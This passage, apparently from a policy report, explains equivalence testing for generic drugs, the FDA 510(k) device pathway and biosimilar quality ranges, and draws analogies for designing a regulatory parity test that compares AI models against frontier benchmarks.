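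Another attempt was the 75/75 rule. *History lessons* (Schütz, 2019) traces it to a 1978 proposal for a group of antidepressants. At least 75 per cent of volunteers had to absorb more than 75 per cent as much from the new product as from the reference. The version the FDA came to use required absorption from the new product to be between 75 and 125 per cent of that from the reference in at least 75 per cent of volunteers. Critics immediately objected that a highly variable product could pass by luck.

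BEBAC applies the competing rules to the same data from 12 volunteers:

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | p = 0.72 | Pass |
| Power approach | Power of 46 per cent, 80 needed | Fail |
| 75/75 rule | 9 of 12 volunteers within the range | Pass |
| Two one-sided tests, raw data, 80–120 per cent | p = 0.053 for "too high", 0.05 needed | Fail |
| 90 per cent interval, logarithms, 80–125 per cent | 87.4 to 121.7 per cent | Pass |

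The verdict changes four times although the data stay the same. The last two rows both use a 20 per cent margin and differ only in the scale on which the analyst applies it.

Treating generics as equivalent because a study found no significant difference could put patients at risk. After poisonings in Austria with phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, Schütz helped compare three approved generics with the original. The AUC of one was 134 per cent of the original's, but the researchers counted it as equivalent because the difference was not significant (p = 0.15). All three would fail today's rule. The confidence interval for this one would run from 96 to 203 per cent, well past the upper limit of 125 per cent. Phenytoin levels can rise out of proportion to the dose, so a patient who switched to this generic might have ended up with far too much of the drug in their blood.

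Medical experts at the FDA chose the 20 per cent margin because they judged that, for most drugs, a difference of that size in blood concentration would not matter clinically. At a hearing in 1986, the agency confirmed the figure and allowed for a 10 per cent margin where patients needed it. Analysts were still using raw data then, with limits of 80 and 120 per cent.

Those limits had to change once analysts took logarithms, because 0.80 and 1.20 are not symmetrical on that scale. A product would have had its best chance of passing if it delivered 98 per cent as much as the original, rather than 100. Everybody agreed that the new limits should be reciprocals, but not on which ones to use. One group wanted to keep the total width of 40 percentage points, which gives limits of about 82 and 122 per cent. A more cautious group wanted to keep the upper limit at 120 per cent, which meant raising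 the lower one to 83.3. A third group wanted to keep the lower limit of 80 per cent, which had served well, and accept an upper limit of 125. Its proposal was adopted, partly because the numbers were convenient. The FDA's guidance of July 1992 then established the 90 per cent interval with limits of 80 and 125 per cent.

Much of this rule is convention. BEBAC says the 20 per cent margin is arbitrary, as any other number would be. The 5 per cent error rate is a custom from general statistics, and nobody derived the choice of 125 over 122 from data about patients. Using one margin for most drugs, whatever condition they treat, is also a convention. The reciprocal limits have a better justification, because they follow from treating a shortfall and an excess alike. In *Bioequivalence*, Carpenter and Tobbell (2011) describe the whole concept as a joint creation of regulators and scientists, neither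 purely technical nor purely legal.

### Tighter limits for sensitive drugs

Some drugs have a narrow therapeutic index, which means that a small change in concentration can make the treatment fail or cause harm. The blood thinner warfarin is an example. For these drugs, *Individualizing therapy* gives narrower limits of 90 to 111 per cent, where the upper limit is again a reciprocal (1/0.90). The EMA applies them to AUC, and to Cmax where the peak matters for safety or effect. Generic A would fail because its interval, 85.9 to 98.5 per cent, extends below 90 per cent.

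The FDA instead ties the limits to how much a person's levels vary from one dose of the original to the next. If s is the standard deviation of that variation on the logarithmic scale, the limits are

exp(±1.054 × s)

With s at 0.10, the limits are 90 and 111 per cent, and they are tighter if the original varies less. The generic must also pass the ordinary test, so the limits can never be wider than 80 to 125 per cent. The FDA also compares the variability of the two products, and requires that the 90 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's standard deviation to the original's not extend above 2.5.

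### Wider limits for variable drugs

Highly variable drugs, by contrast, are allowed wider limits. *Implementation of a Reference-Scaled Average Bioequivalence Approach for Highly Variable Generic Drug* (Davit, Chen and colleagues, 2012) defines these as drugs whose levels vary by 30 per cent or more within the same person. Even a perfect copy of such a drug can fail the ordinary test unless the company recruits very many volunteers. Pharmaceutical scientists generally accept the wider limits because the original drug has proved safe and effective even though its levels already swing widely in patients.

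The EMA widens the limits for Cmax, but not for AUC, to

exp(±0.760 × s)

The constant is 0.223 divided by 0.294, where 0.294 is the value of s at 30 per cent variability. The limits therefore start at exactly 80 and 125 per cent, and they widen smoothly until variability reaches 50 per cent. The company also has to justify treating a larger difference in Cmax as clinically unimportant.

The FDA allows scaling for both measures once s is at least 0.294. Its criterion is

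(difference in mean logarithms)² − 0.797 × s² ≤ 0

and the 95 per cent upper confidence bound of the left side has to meet it. The constant 0.797 is (0.223/0.25)². Because the FDA divides by 0.25 rather than 0.294, its implied limits jump to about 77 and 130 per cent as soon as scaling begins. They have no cap, but the observed average ratio still has to be within 80 to 125 per cent. *Comparative Bioequivalence and Safety Evaluation of Ibuprofen/Phenylephrine Hydrochloride Fixed‐Dose Combination Tablets* reports a trial that used this method for phenylephrine, a highly variable decongestant.

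| Variability of the original | EMA limits for Cmax (per cent) | Limits implied by the FDA formula (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30 per cent | 80.0–125.0 | 80.0–125.0 |
| 40 per cent | 74.6–134.0 | 70.9–141.0 |
| 50 per cent | 69.8–143.2 | 65.6–152.4 |
| 60 per cent | 69.8–143.2 | 61.0–164.0 |

Generic B could benefit from this. A standard error of 0.10 with 24 volunteers corresponds to an s of about 0.35, for which the EMA's limits would be roughly 77 to 130 per cent. If the earlier figures were for Cmax, the interval of 78.3 to 110.4 per cent would now be acceptable. The company would first have to run a different kind of trial, in which volunteers take the original more than once, to measure how much the original's results vary within the same person.

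Regulators are negotiating common rules through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Its M13A guideline, which the FDA issued in October 2024 and the EU began to apply in January 2025, keeps the ordinary limits of 80.00 to 125.00 per cent. It leaves sensitive and highly variable drugs to a third guideline, M13C. *Navigating the Draft ICH M13B Additional Strengths Biowaiver Guideline* (Zhang, Tampal and Raines, 2025) gives June 2027 as the expected date for a consultation draft of M13C, so the two agencies' formulas will probably continue to differ for some time.

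### Average patients and individual patients

In the 12-volunteer example, three people had levels between 54 and 77 per cent higher with the new product than with the reference. The average ratio was only 103 per cent, because most of the others had slightly lower levels. Some of these differences may have been random variation from one dose to the next, but a generic could in principle match the original on average and still suit some patients badly.

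In 1997 and 1999, the FDA proposed supplementing the comparison of averages with two stricter concepts. Population bioequivalence also compared how widely levels varied across patients, so that a doctor could prescribe either product to somebody new to the drug. Individual bioequivalence was meant for patients already taking one product who might switch to the other. Its criterion added up three things and divided them by the original's within-person variance:

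[(difference in means)² + (variation in that difference between people) + (within-person variance of generic − within-person variance of original)] / (within-person variance of original)

In this formula, a generic's lower variability compared with the original could offset a larger difference in averages. Measuring the separate terms also required trials in which volunteers took each product more than once. The FDA never made the new tests a general requirement, and by 2003 it was again recommending the comparison of averages.

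Senn had argued that the individual test had no regulatory purpose. A bioequivalence trial exists to spare a company an expensive development programme when a cheaper study is enough. If a company ran its own clinical trials of a rival product, nobody would ask it to prove that patients could switch. AstraZeneca, for instance, developed its own version of formoterol after Novartis, and presumably did not have to show that the two were interchangeable. It would be inconsistent to ask more of a company that relied on a bioequivalence trial.

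Senn objects that requiring regulators to check switching for every new medicine would affect practically all drug development, because patients change treatments all the time. A patient who does well on the original is also more likely than a new patient to do well on the generic, because the main reasons for a bad response, such as poor absorption, usually apply to both products. If insurers force patients to switch, the government can forbid that without keeping the cheaper product from everybody else.

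The argument is persuasive for approval. It is less persuasive for a patient whose epilepsy is under control and whose pharmacist switches them to a different tablet, because Senn's protection depends on substitution rules that may not exist.

### How well the rule has worked

A 2009 review by Davit and colleagues collected the 2,070 single-dose studies supporting the generic tablets and capsules that the FDA approved from 1996 to 2007. The average difference between generic and original was 3.56 per cent for AUC and 4.35 per cent for Cmax, and generics did not tend to be higher or lower. AUC differed by less than 10 per cent in 97.6 per cent of the studies, and Cmax did in 91.5 per cent. Most of the 49 studies in which AUC differed by 10 per cent or more tested highly variable drugs, and none tested a drug with a narrow therapeutic index.

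These figures are reassuring about the products on sale but are weaker evidence about the rule, because every study in the review had passed. Companies did not have to submit all their failed studies until July 2009. *Effect of the Similarity of Formulations and Excipients of Approved Generic Drug* later reported that, of 133 applications for 19 drugs, only seven contained failed or inadequate studies, and four of those studies had simply been too small. These products, too, were all eventually approved.

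Evidence from patients is more informative. The 2009 review cites a comparison of 49,673 users of the heart drug metoprolol, which found no difference in serious cardiovascular events between the brand and generics. It also cites a meta-analysis of 47 studies of cardiovascular drugs, in which nearly all clinical outcomes were similar. The evidence on warfarin is less clear. Blood clotting did not change significantly in 182 patients whose health plan switched them to a generic, but in Israel some of 975 patients needed higher doses after a switch to another version. The Israeli analysis was retrospective, so something other than the new version may have contributed.

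Medical societies have remained cautious. The American Academy of Neurology opposes substitution of epilepsy drugs without the doctor's approval, and the American Society of Transplantation wants patients to tell their doctors about any switch to a generic or from one generic to another. Each generic has to match only the original, so two generics can differ more from each other than either does from the original. The FDA has encouraged manufacturers to investigate reports of treatment failure, but said it had neither the resources to run clinical studies itself nor the authority to make the industry run them.

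*Generic-reference and generic-generic bioequivalence of forty-two, randomly-selected, on-market generic products* looked at individual volunteers rather than averages. Across 14 drugs, 16 per cent of the individual AUC ratios and 32 per cent of the Cmax ratios were more than 25 per cent away from equality. But a person's drug levels also vary between two doses of the same tablet. If that variation were 15 per cent, about 23 per cent of the ratios would be that far from equality even for identical products. Researchers could tell a real problem from this variation only by giving each volunteer repeated doses of both tablets.

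A pass also applies only to the conditions of the trial. One generic version of cyclosporine, a drug that prevents organ rejection, was bioequivalent to the original when volunteers took it in water, but its manufacturer found that it was not bioequivalent when taken in apple juice.

### What a stand-in measure needs

Blood levels are useful to regulators because researchers have connected them to a drug's effects on patients. The original went through clinical trials, the generic contains the same molecule, and doctors have some idea of what happens to a patient when the concentration rises or falls by 20 per cent. In the early 1980s, makers of original drugs tried to disprove this connection by looking for products that produced the same blood levels but different effects in patients, but according to BEBAC they failed.

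Regulators sometimes accept a laboratory test in place of a human trial, but only where they can justify the connection between the two. ICH's *Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2026), the second guideline in the M13 series, lets a company test additional strengths of a tablet by comparing how quickly they dissolve. At least one strength must already have passed a human trial, and the others normally need the same ingredients in the same proportions.

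In a parity test for AI, a regulator could measure benchmark scores much as a laboratory measures AUC, but equal scores would be much weaker evidence of equal effects than equal blood levels are. Two rival models are more like two different drugs than two tablets of the same drug. Equal AUCs don't show that two different drugs have the same effect, and two models with equal scores on a written biology exam may differ in how much they help somebody carry out an experiment.

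To justify a 5-point margin on such an exam, the regulator would need evidence of what a 5-point difference means in practice. It could, for instance, have people attempt the same laboratory task with the help of different models, and check whether models with similar exam scores were similarly helpful. It would also need a reason to widen the margin for a noisy benchmark. The wider limits for variable drugs reflect swings in drug levels that patients already experience, whereas a benchmark may be noisy only because it has too few questions.

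## Medical devices: substantial equivalence judged without a fixed number

Regulators can compare two tablets on a single scale, the level of drug in the blood. Medical devices range from scalpels to blood tests and artificial hips, so they have no such common scale. A new device in the United States still usually passes review by comparison with an older one, but there is no general margin for how much the two may differ. FDA reviewers work through a fixed series of questions and use their judgement at each.

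The 510(k) procedure is named after a section of the US law on food, drugs and cosmetics. Since 28 May 1976, that law has sorted devices into three classes by how much control they need. A new device starts in Class III, the strictest, where the manufacturer normally needs premarket approval, which means proving directly that the device is safe and effective. The manufacturer can avoid this by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already lawfully on the US market. The new device then joins the predicate's class and has to meet the same requirements. A 510(k) decision therefore classifies a product as well as permitting its sale, and in this respect it is more like the AI Act's rule than the test for generic medicines is.

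Section 513(i), which Congress added in 1990, defines substantial equivalence. The two devices must have the same intended use. They must also have the same technological characteristics, or the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective despite the differences, and that these raise no "different questions of safety and effectiveness". The FDA's guidance *The 510(k) Program* (2014) arranges these conditions in order:

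1. Is the predicate legally marketed? If not, the new device fails.
2. Do the devices have the same intended use? If not, it fails.
3. Do they have the same technological characteristics? If so, it passes.
4. If they don't, do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If so, it fails.
5. Are the test methods acceptable, and do the data demonstrate equivalence? It needs a yes to both.

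### A surgical stapler goes through the steps

The guidance includes a sample application for a fictional device, the Brand X stapler. A doctor passes it down the patient's throat and staples part of the stomach to the oesophagus to create a barrier against acid reflux.

The manufacturer names Brand Z, which also folds and fastens tissue from the inside, as its predicate. A predicate can be a device that was on the market before 28 May 1976 and doesn't need premarket approval, one that the FDA has moved down from Class III, or one that itself passed a 510(k) review. It can be any age. A device can't be a predicate if the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it to be adulterated or misbranded. A manufacturer can cite several predicates, but it can't take the intended use from one and the technology from another that has a different use.

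Brand X and Brand Z have the same intended use, which is to treat reflux by joining tissue in the oesophagus and stomach. Their labels differ slightly in their indications for use, the exact conditions and patients the device is meant for. The FDA allows such differences if the general purpose stays the same, but a narrower claim can amount to a new use. For example, a device cleared for destroying heart tissue needed a fresh assessment when its manufacturer wanted to sell it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. That treatment requires a long pattern of scars and carries additional risks. New intended uses account for only about 10 per cent of refusals.

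Brand X differs from Brand Z in its technology. It uses staples, finds its position with ultrasound, grips the tissue differently and has a built-in endoscope, the flexible viewing tube that Brand Z needs as a separate instrument. The reviewer must decide whether these differences raise "different questions", which the FDA defines as questions that did not apply to the predicate and that pose a significant concern for the new device. Brand X passes this step because reviewers can ask of both devices whether the fastener holds and whether it injures the patient. A laser for dissecting embryos would fail in a comparison with a mechanical cutter, because the effect of heat on the embryo is a concern only for the laser. The FDA rarely refuses a device at this step.

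Brand X's manufacturer supplies data from laboratory tests, a study of 16 pigs and a main clinical study of 72 patients, because researchers don't yet understand well how laboratory results for such devices relate to results in patients.

### How close is close enough

The clinical study has one numerical target, which is for the share of patients who have improved by more than half on a score of symptoms and quality of life six months after the procedure. The lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for that share has to be at least 53 per cent. Of the 66 patients in the analysis, 75 per cent improved by that much. The usual formula gives an interval from about 65 to 85 per cent, so the device passes easily.

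But the study had no comparison group, so the 53 per cent target is a fixed pass mark for Brand X alone, not an equivalence margin. To compare Brand X with Brand Z, the manufacturer relies on published results. The median score improved by 79.3 per cent with Brand X and by 79.2 per cent with Brand Z, but the application gives no confidence interval for the difference.

The side effects are harder to call a match:

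| Side effect | Brand X (per cent of patients) | Brand Z (per cent of patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 32 | 17 |
| Sore throat | 21 | 15 |
| Abdominal pain | 5 | 44 |

The sample application concludes that the two safety profiles are similar. For chest pain, the 95 per cent interval for Brand X is about 21 to 43 per cent, entirely above Brand Z's 17 per cent, although Brand Z's figure is also uncertain. A reviewer could reasonably decide that Brand X's much lower rate of abdominal pain makes up for its higher rate of chest pain, but another could disagree, and the guidance gives no number to decide between them.

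Some devices allow a tighter comparison. The manufacturer of a new blood glucose meter compares the meter's readings with those of an accurate laboratory instrument, then checks whether the meter is as accurate as the predicate was when tested against the same kind of standard. The general guidance still doesn't specify how close the two accuracies must be, and leaves such details to separate documents on particular types of device.

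The FDA defends this flexibility by arguing that the devices it reviews are diverse and the technology keeps changing. It also distinguishes between two kinds of refusal. If a device has a new intended use or raises different questions, it belongs in Class III and more data can't make it substantially equivalent. If the data are insufficient, the manufacturer can apply again with better data. This resembles the difference between a shortfall and an inconclusive result in a statistical test, except that an inconclusive 510(k) keeps the product off the market.

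### When the FDA asks for tests on patients

Reviewers start with the cheapest evidence that might be enough. They look first at the device's description, then at laboratory tests, then at animal studies or tests of whether its materials harm living tissue, and only then at clinical data. By law, the FDA may request only the minimum information needed to decide on equivalence. In 2014, its main device office asked for clinical data in fewer than 10 per cent of submissions.

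More evidence is necessary as the differences grow. A draft guidance, *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical Data in Premarket Notification* (2023), describes four situations in which the FDA may want clinical data:

- The new device has different indications for use, such as treating sicker patients.
- Its technology differs, for example because an implant dissolves in the body when earlier ones did not.
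- Laboratory and animal tests can't answer the question. A device for treating schizophrenia is an example, because such tests predict its effects on patients poorly.
- Doctors or regulators have discovered a new or greater risk in the predicate.

The last situation, which was not in the 2014 list, doesn't depend on any difference between the devices. It arises when the FDA has learned something about the original since clearing it, even if the new device is a close copy.

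The draft's example of implant sizes shows that reviewers are more willing to interpolate between known products than to extrapolate beyond them. If a company adds sizes between the smallest and largest already cleared for that type of implant, laboratory tests will probably be enough, but the FDA may want clinical data if the new size would be the smallest or largest of its type.

### Better in one respect and worse in another

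A new device may work better than its predicate but cause more injuries. In *Benefit-Risk Factors to Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence in Premarket Notifications (510(k))* (2018), the FDA sorts such cases by comparing the total benefits and total risks of the two devices:

| | Higher risk | Equal or lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal or higher benefit** | Weigh the benefits against the risks | Generally equivalent |
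| **Lower benefit** | Generally not equivalent | Weigh the benefits against the risks |

Reviewers consider several factors, none of which has a fixed weight: how large, likely and lasting each benefit and harm is, how certain the evidence is, and whether a warning or training could reduce the risk. They may also consider what patients are willing to accept. According to Hogan Lovells' *A decade later, FDA updates its patient preference information guidance*, the FDA's 2026 guidance on patient preferences expressly recognises their relevance to 510(k) submissions.

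In one of the FDA's hypothetical cases, a synthetic condom is compared with a latex predicate. In a clinical study, the synthetic condom meets a non-inferiority target for slipping and breaking combined, but it slips slightly more often than the latex one. The FDA would probably still find it equivalent, because people with a latex allergy need an alternative and the label can tell everyone else not to use it.

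In another case, a laser for toenail fungus uses much less power than its predicate and is safer, but fewer patients respond to it. The manufacturer's photographs and data are also inconsistent, so the FDA would probably refuse it. A sleep apnoea device that works less well than its predicate and causes more complications would fail without any weighing of benefits against risks.

Under the guidance, a higher risk or a lower benefit will generally lead to a refusal. But in all three of its examples where both risk and benefit increase, the device would probably pass. The examples are illustrations and don't predict real decisions, but they suggest that a reviewer who sees a substantial new benefit has considerable discretion to accept a new risk.

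### Equivalent does not mean safe

The main objection to the 510(k) process is that a new device's equivalence to an older one is only as reassuring as the evidence that the older one is safe. The US Supreme Court made this point in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed, allegedly because of a defect in the wire connecting it to her heart. Medtronic, the manufacturer, argued that federal regulation of the device barred her claims under state law. The Court let the case proceed. It described the 510(k) process as "focused on equivalence, not safety", and noted that a review took 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 hours for premarket approval.

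In 2011, the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the US government, reached a similar conclusion in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*, a report the FDA had requested. The first predicates were devices on sale before 1976, and nobody had systematically assessed their safety and effectiveness. The committee concluded that the process could not become a real evaluation of safety and effectiveness while its standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device, and it recommended replacing the process. It did not claim that the devices on the market were unsafe, and the available data were too poor to show how safe they were.

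The FDA agreed that the process needed improvement but wanted to keep it. AdvaMed, the industry's trade association, rejected the recommendation, saying it would replace a working system with an untried and unspecified one. In its 2014 guidance, the FDA acknowledges that the standard is comparative but argues that safety and effectiveness underlie every decision. Its reason is that reviewers rely partly on an earlier finding that the predicate's class of controls gives reasonable assurance of both. The wire in the *Lohr* case was cleared in 1982, eight years before Congress wrote the present definition of substantial equivalence into law.

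The FDA's argument is convincing when clinical studies or long use provide good evidence about the predicate. It is much weaker when the predicate was cleared only by comparison with an older device, which was itself cleared by comparison with another.

Figures on recalls support both sides. Ralph Hall, a law professor whose work the industry has often cited, found that fewer than 0.5 per cent of 510(k) submissions led to a Class I recall, the kind that involves a risk of serious injury or death. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) found that 80 of the 113 devices with such recalls from 2005 to 2009 had come through the 510(k) process. Both findings can be true because most reviewed devices take this route, so 510(k) devices can make up most of the serious recalls even if each one has a low chance of a recall. Recalls also miss devices that don't work well.

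### Ninety-five ancestors of a hip implant

A device that passes can itself become a predicate, so comparisons can form long chains. The best-known case is the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal artificial hip from DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, which reached the US market without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. British registry data showed that roughly one in eight patients with these hips needed another operation within five years.

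Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced the implant's predicates through more than five decades and found 95 of them. Some were early metal hips that had gone out of use because too many needed replacing. Each new device only had to resemble the one before, so small changes in shape, size and material could add up to an implant quite unlike the earliest ones. A series of statistical comparisons can drift in the same way, even when each one has a margin.

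This case also involved a gap in the law that has since narrowed. Metal-on-metal hips were in Class III, but some Class III device types that predated 1976 could use the 510(k) process until the FDA required premarket approval for that type. The FDA did not require it for these hips until 2016.

Two studies published in *JAMA* in 2023 examined predicates that had been recalled. Kadakia and colleagues studied devices with Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021, and found that about 44 per cent had used a predicate that also had a Class I recall. New devices with such predicates were about six times as likely to have a Class I recall as those without. Everhart and colleagues analysed roughly 35,000 clearances and also found more recalls among devices whose predicates had unresolved recalls. These associations may partly reflect the fact that some kinds of device, such as infusion pumps, are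 riskier than others. A recall can also concern a labelling or manufacturing error that the new device doesn't share. But the studies show that companies can base new devices on products with serious recalls, because a recall by the manufacturer doesn't by itself disqualify a predicate.

Companies may also have a commercial reason to compare a new device with one of their own. *How medical device startups describe their products may affect clearance times* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a study of 239 venture-backed firms. Firms that compared their second product with their own earlier device tended to get clearance sooner. The study covered only successful applications, so it can't show whether this choice also improves the chance of clearance.

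### The unfinished reforms

In November 2018, the FDA announced plans to modernise the process and noted that nearly a fifth of clearances relied on predicates more than ten years old. It issued three draft guidances on 7 September 2023, which its staff presented in a webinar, *CDRH's New Draft Guidances to Continue to Modernize the 510(k) Program* (2023). (CDRH is the FDA's centre for devices.) Besides the draft on clinical data, there was one on implants and one on predicates, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification*. Lockwood, in *FDA new guidance for predicate devices*, lists the four practices that the last of these recommends. Manufacturers should prefer predicates that

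- went through well-established test methods,
- meet or exceed the expected level of safety and performance,
- have no unresolved safety problems connected with their design or use, and
- have had no design-related recall.

These practices would address part of the problem described in the *JAMA* studies, but they are only recommendations. They would not stop a company from choosing a recalled predicate or limit the length of a chain of predicates.

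Progress has been slow. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts all three documents on an "Under Construction" list, below the FDA's two lists of priorities. The agency's web page of the same name says that work on these documents depends on resources. It also sets a target of acting on 80 per cent of drafts within three years after comments close, a period that ends in December 2026 for the 2023 drafts. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists AI-enabled devices, generative AI and surgical robots among the agency's top priorities for the next fiscal year.

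### A series of questions for AI models

A parity test for AI could follow the order of the questions in the 510(k) process, though no regulator has proposed using the process this way. The right-hand column below is only an illustration.

| Question for a device | Possible question for an AI model |
|---|---|
| Is the predicate legally marketed? | Is the reference on the regulator's dated list of frontier models? |
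| Do both have the same intended use? | Can both models attempt the same range of tasks? |
| Do both have the same technological characteristics? | Did the developers build the models in similar ways, and do people use them with similar tools? |
| Do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? | Could the differences give the candidate abilities that the usual benchmarks miss? |
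| Are the methods acceptable, and do the data show equivalence? | Do valid tests show that the candidate is not worse by more than the margin? |

This order helps because testers would check whether a comparison makes sense before they calculate anything. Suppose the reference mostly answers written questions, while the candidate can work for hours with software tools. A regulator that went straight to exam scores might find that the candidate scores clearly lower and overlook what it can do with those tools. This difference would trigger additional tests under the table's fourth question.

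The 2023 draft on clinical data suggests two further reasons to require more testing. The first is that a model is larger than any of its predecessors, in which case it would need the full set of tests. A short set might be enough for a model whose size falls between two versions that testers have already examined, if it has the same design and tools. The second is that somebody discovers a dangerous ability in the reference model that the original tests missed. The regulator should then look for that ability in the candidate too, even if the benchmark scores have not changed.

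However, two of the device rules would have to change. The first lets devices with the same technology pass at the third question. Two AI models of similar design can have very different abilities if one had better training data, so similar design could reduce the amount of testing but not replace it. The second keeps a device that is too unusual for any comparison in Class III, the strictest class. An AI model that is too unusual to compare would fall outside the stricter class unless the compute presumption or a Commission decision put it there. Without a special rule, a developer could therefore escape extra duties by building something unfamiliar.

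The question about intended use is the hardest to transfer to AI models. The FDA reads a device's purpose mainly from its proposed label, and a stapler for reflux has few other uses. The provider of a general-purpose model could label it a customer service assistant, but the model could still write software or answer questions about chemistry. The FDA faces a similar problem with devices that use generative AI, and has asked for comments on a "competency-based" approach to them, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. For a parity test, the regulator would similarly have to specify which abilities count, because it couldn't rely on the provider's label.

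Device makers also want to be found equivalent, so they choose a predicate close to their product, play down the differences and supply more data if the FDA has doubts. An AI provider that wanted to avoid such a finding would pick the strongest model available as its reference and argue that every unusual feature makes the two incomparable. The FDA can leave words such as "significant" undefined partly because a manufacturer that fails to persuade the reviewer can't sell its device. An AI provider could use the same vagueness to dispute a finding that its model matches the frontier.

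## Biosimilar medicines and genetically modified crops: comparing many measurements at once

Regulators compare generic tablets on two measures of drug levels, and they judge devices without a general numerical limit. For biological medicines and genetically modified (GM) crops, laboratories can measure dozens of properties precisely, but for most of these nobody knows how large a difference would harm a patient or a consumer. Regulators therefore base many of their limits on how much batches of the original medicine, or ordinary varieties of the crop, differ among themselves, and check whether the new product stays within that range.

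### Why a biological medicine has no exact copy

Aspirin is a molecule of 21 atoms, and any competent manufacturer can make identical copies of it. A therapeutic antibody has more than 20,000 atoms, and living cells have to make it. The manufacturer gives the cells a gene for the protein, grows them in tanks and purifies the protein they produce. The cells also attach sugars and other chemical groups to the protein, not always in the same places, and the protein folds into a shape that depends partly on weak bonds. Light, heat and storage can also alter it. The FDA's *Development of Therapeutic Protein Biosimilars* (2025) therefore treats some variation as normal, both within a lot (a manufacturing batch) and between lots.

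A biosimilar is another company's version of such a medicine. Its maker has no direct knowledge of how the original manufacturer makes the medicine and has to use its own cells, equipment and process. Under US law, the biosimilar must be "highly similar" to a single reference product already licensed in the United States, apart from minor differences in clinically inactive components. It must also have "no clinically meaningful differences" from the reference product in safety, purity and potency. The law sets no numerical limit for either requirement.

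Regulators interpret these words using the pharmacological principle that a protein's structure determines which targets in the body it binds to, and so what it does there. The European Medicines Agency's *Reflection paper on a tailored clinical approach in biosimilar development* (2026) uses this principle to infer that two proteins with highly similar structures will have the same clinical effect.

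### When the original manufacturer changes its process

Companies had to compare versions of their own proteins long before biosimilars existed, because they change their factories, equipment and cells. In 1996, the FDA described how a company could show that such a change had done no harm, using laboratory tests and, where necessary, studies in animals and people. It has since approved many changes on laboratory data alone. ICH, the body that harmonises medicines rules, developed the approach into its Q5E guideline, which the FDA issued in 2005.

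Q5E calls the products before and after a change comparable if their measurable properties, or quality attributes, are highly similar and the change has not harmed safety or efficacy. The products need not be identical, but existing knowledge must be good enough to predict that the remaining differences won't matter to patients. According to the European Medicines Agency, companies have used such comparisons since the 1990s to replace the stock of cells that produces a medicine, or even to switch to a different kind of cell, without a new efficacy trial.

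This history makes it hard to justify requiring clinical trials for every biosimilar. If patients can safely receive a medicine after its original maker switches to a new kind of cell, a rival's version is not obviously more suspect. The FDA still expects more data from the rival, because the original manufacturer knows its product and process thoroughly and has already set controls and limits for them, while the rival has to develop its own process.

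### Ranking the attributes by risk

A biosimilar developer starts by listing the attributes that characterise the original medicine, such as its potency, its pattern of sugars and its impurities. It then ranks them by how much they could affect patients. The FDA asks developers to consider the protein's activity, how the body processes the medicine, how the body responds, safety, efficacy and immunogenicity (the tendency to provoke an immune reaction). An attribute that is high-risk for any one of these counts as high-risk overall, so a low risk to efficacy can't offset a high risk to safety.

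The developer should also rank an attribute higher, even if it seems minor, when scientists don't know how a change in it would affect patients. But when the developer chooses the analysis, attributes with a known high risk take priority over those ranked high only because of uncertainty.

The rank affects how strictly the developer compares the products. The FDA suggests numerical limits for attributes of high or moderate risk, while a visual comparison of graphs may be enough for the lowest-risk ones. A few critical attributes can't have a numerical range. For example, the sequence of amino acids, the units that make up the protein, either matches or doesn't, although the FDA may accept small differences at the ends of the chain if the developer explains them.

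### The quality range

The usual limits for a numerical attribute are a quality range, which the developer calculates from its own measurements of the original:

mean − X × SD to mean + X × SD

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the original's lots spread around their mean. The developer has to justify the multiplier X. The FDA has generally found 3 adequate, but may want a smaller value for a high-risk attribute.

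Suppose ten lots of the original have a mean potency of 100 units and a standard deviation of 3. With a multiplier of 3, the range runs from 91 to 109. If potency follows a bell-shaped curve, nearly all of the original's lots should fall inside that range. The FDA gives 90 per cent of the biosimilar's lots falling inside the range as an example of a sufficient result. By that criterion, a company that tested ten lots could have one outside the range, but if it tested only six, they would all have to be inside. For highly critical attributes such as potency, the European Medicines Agency expects every lot to be inside.

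The range depends heavily on which lots the developer tests. The FDA recommends testing at least ten lots of the original, acquired over enough time that their expiry dates span several years, and six to ten lots of the biosimilar. Its European counterpart has found that 15 to 30 lots of the original work best in many cases. The developer has to account for every lot it acquired and justify leaving any out. It should normally exclude expired lots, because decay could make the original look more variable than it is and widen the range.

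Poor measurement has the same effect. If the original's true standard deviation is 3 units and the laboratory's own error adds a standard deviation of 4, the developer will observe a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The range then runs from 85 to 115, and a poor copy has a better chance of passing. The European Medicines Agency therefore wants methods accurate enough for the results to reflect mainly real differences between lots. A developer who blames an awkward result on laboratory error has to support that explanation with data.

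### The statistical test that the FDA withdrew

In September 2017, the FDA proposed a formal equivalence test for the riskiest attributes. Companies would have applied the two one-sided tests procedure to the difference between the two products' means. The margin was 1.5 times the standard deviation of the original's lots, so the limits would have been wider for a more variable original.

The FDA withdrew the draft on 21 June 2018 after considering public comments (FDA, 2018). Center for Biosimilars' *FDA Withdraws Draft Guidance on Statistical Approaches to Evaluate Analytical Similarity* reports that the comments covered issues that could affect the cost and efficiency of development, including how many lots of the original medicine a company would need.

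The number of lots mattered because identical products are more likely to fail when fewer lots are tested. With ten lots of each product and the same variability in both, the 90 per cent confidence interval extends about 0.78 standard deviations on either side of the observed difference. The products can then pass with an observed difference of up to 0.72 standard deviations, and two identical products would pass roughly 90 per cent of the time. With six lots each, the interval extends 1.05 standard deviations and the observed difference can be no more than 0.45, so identical products would pass less than 60 per cent of the time.

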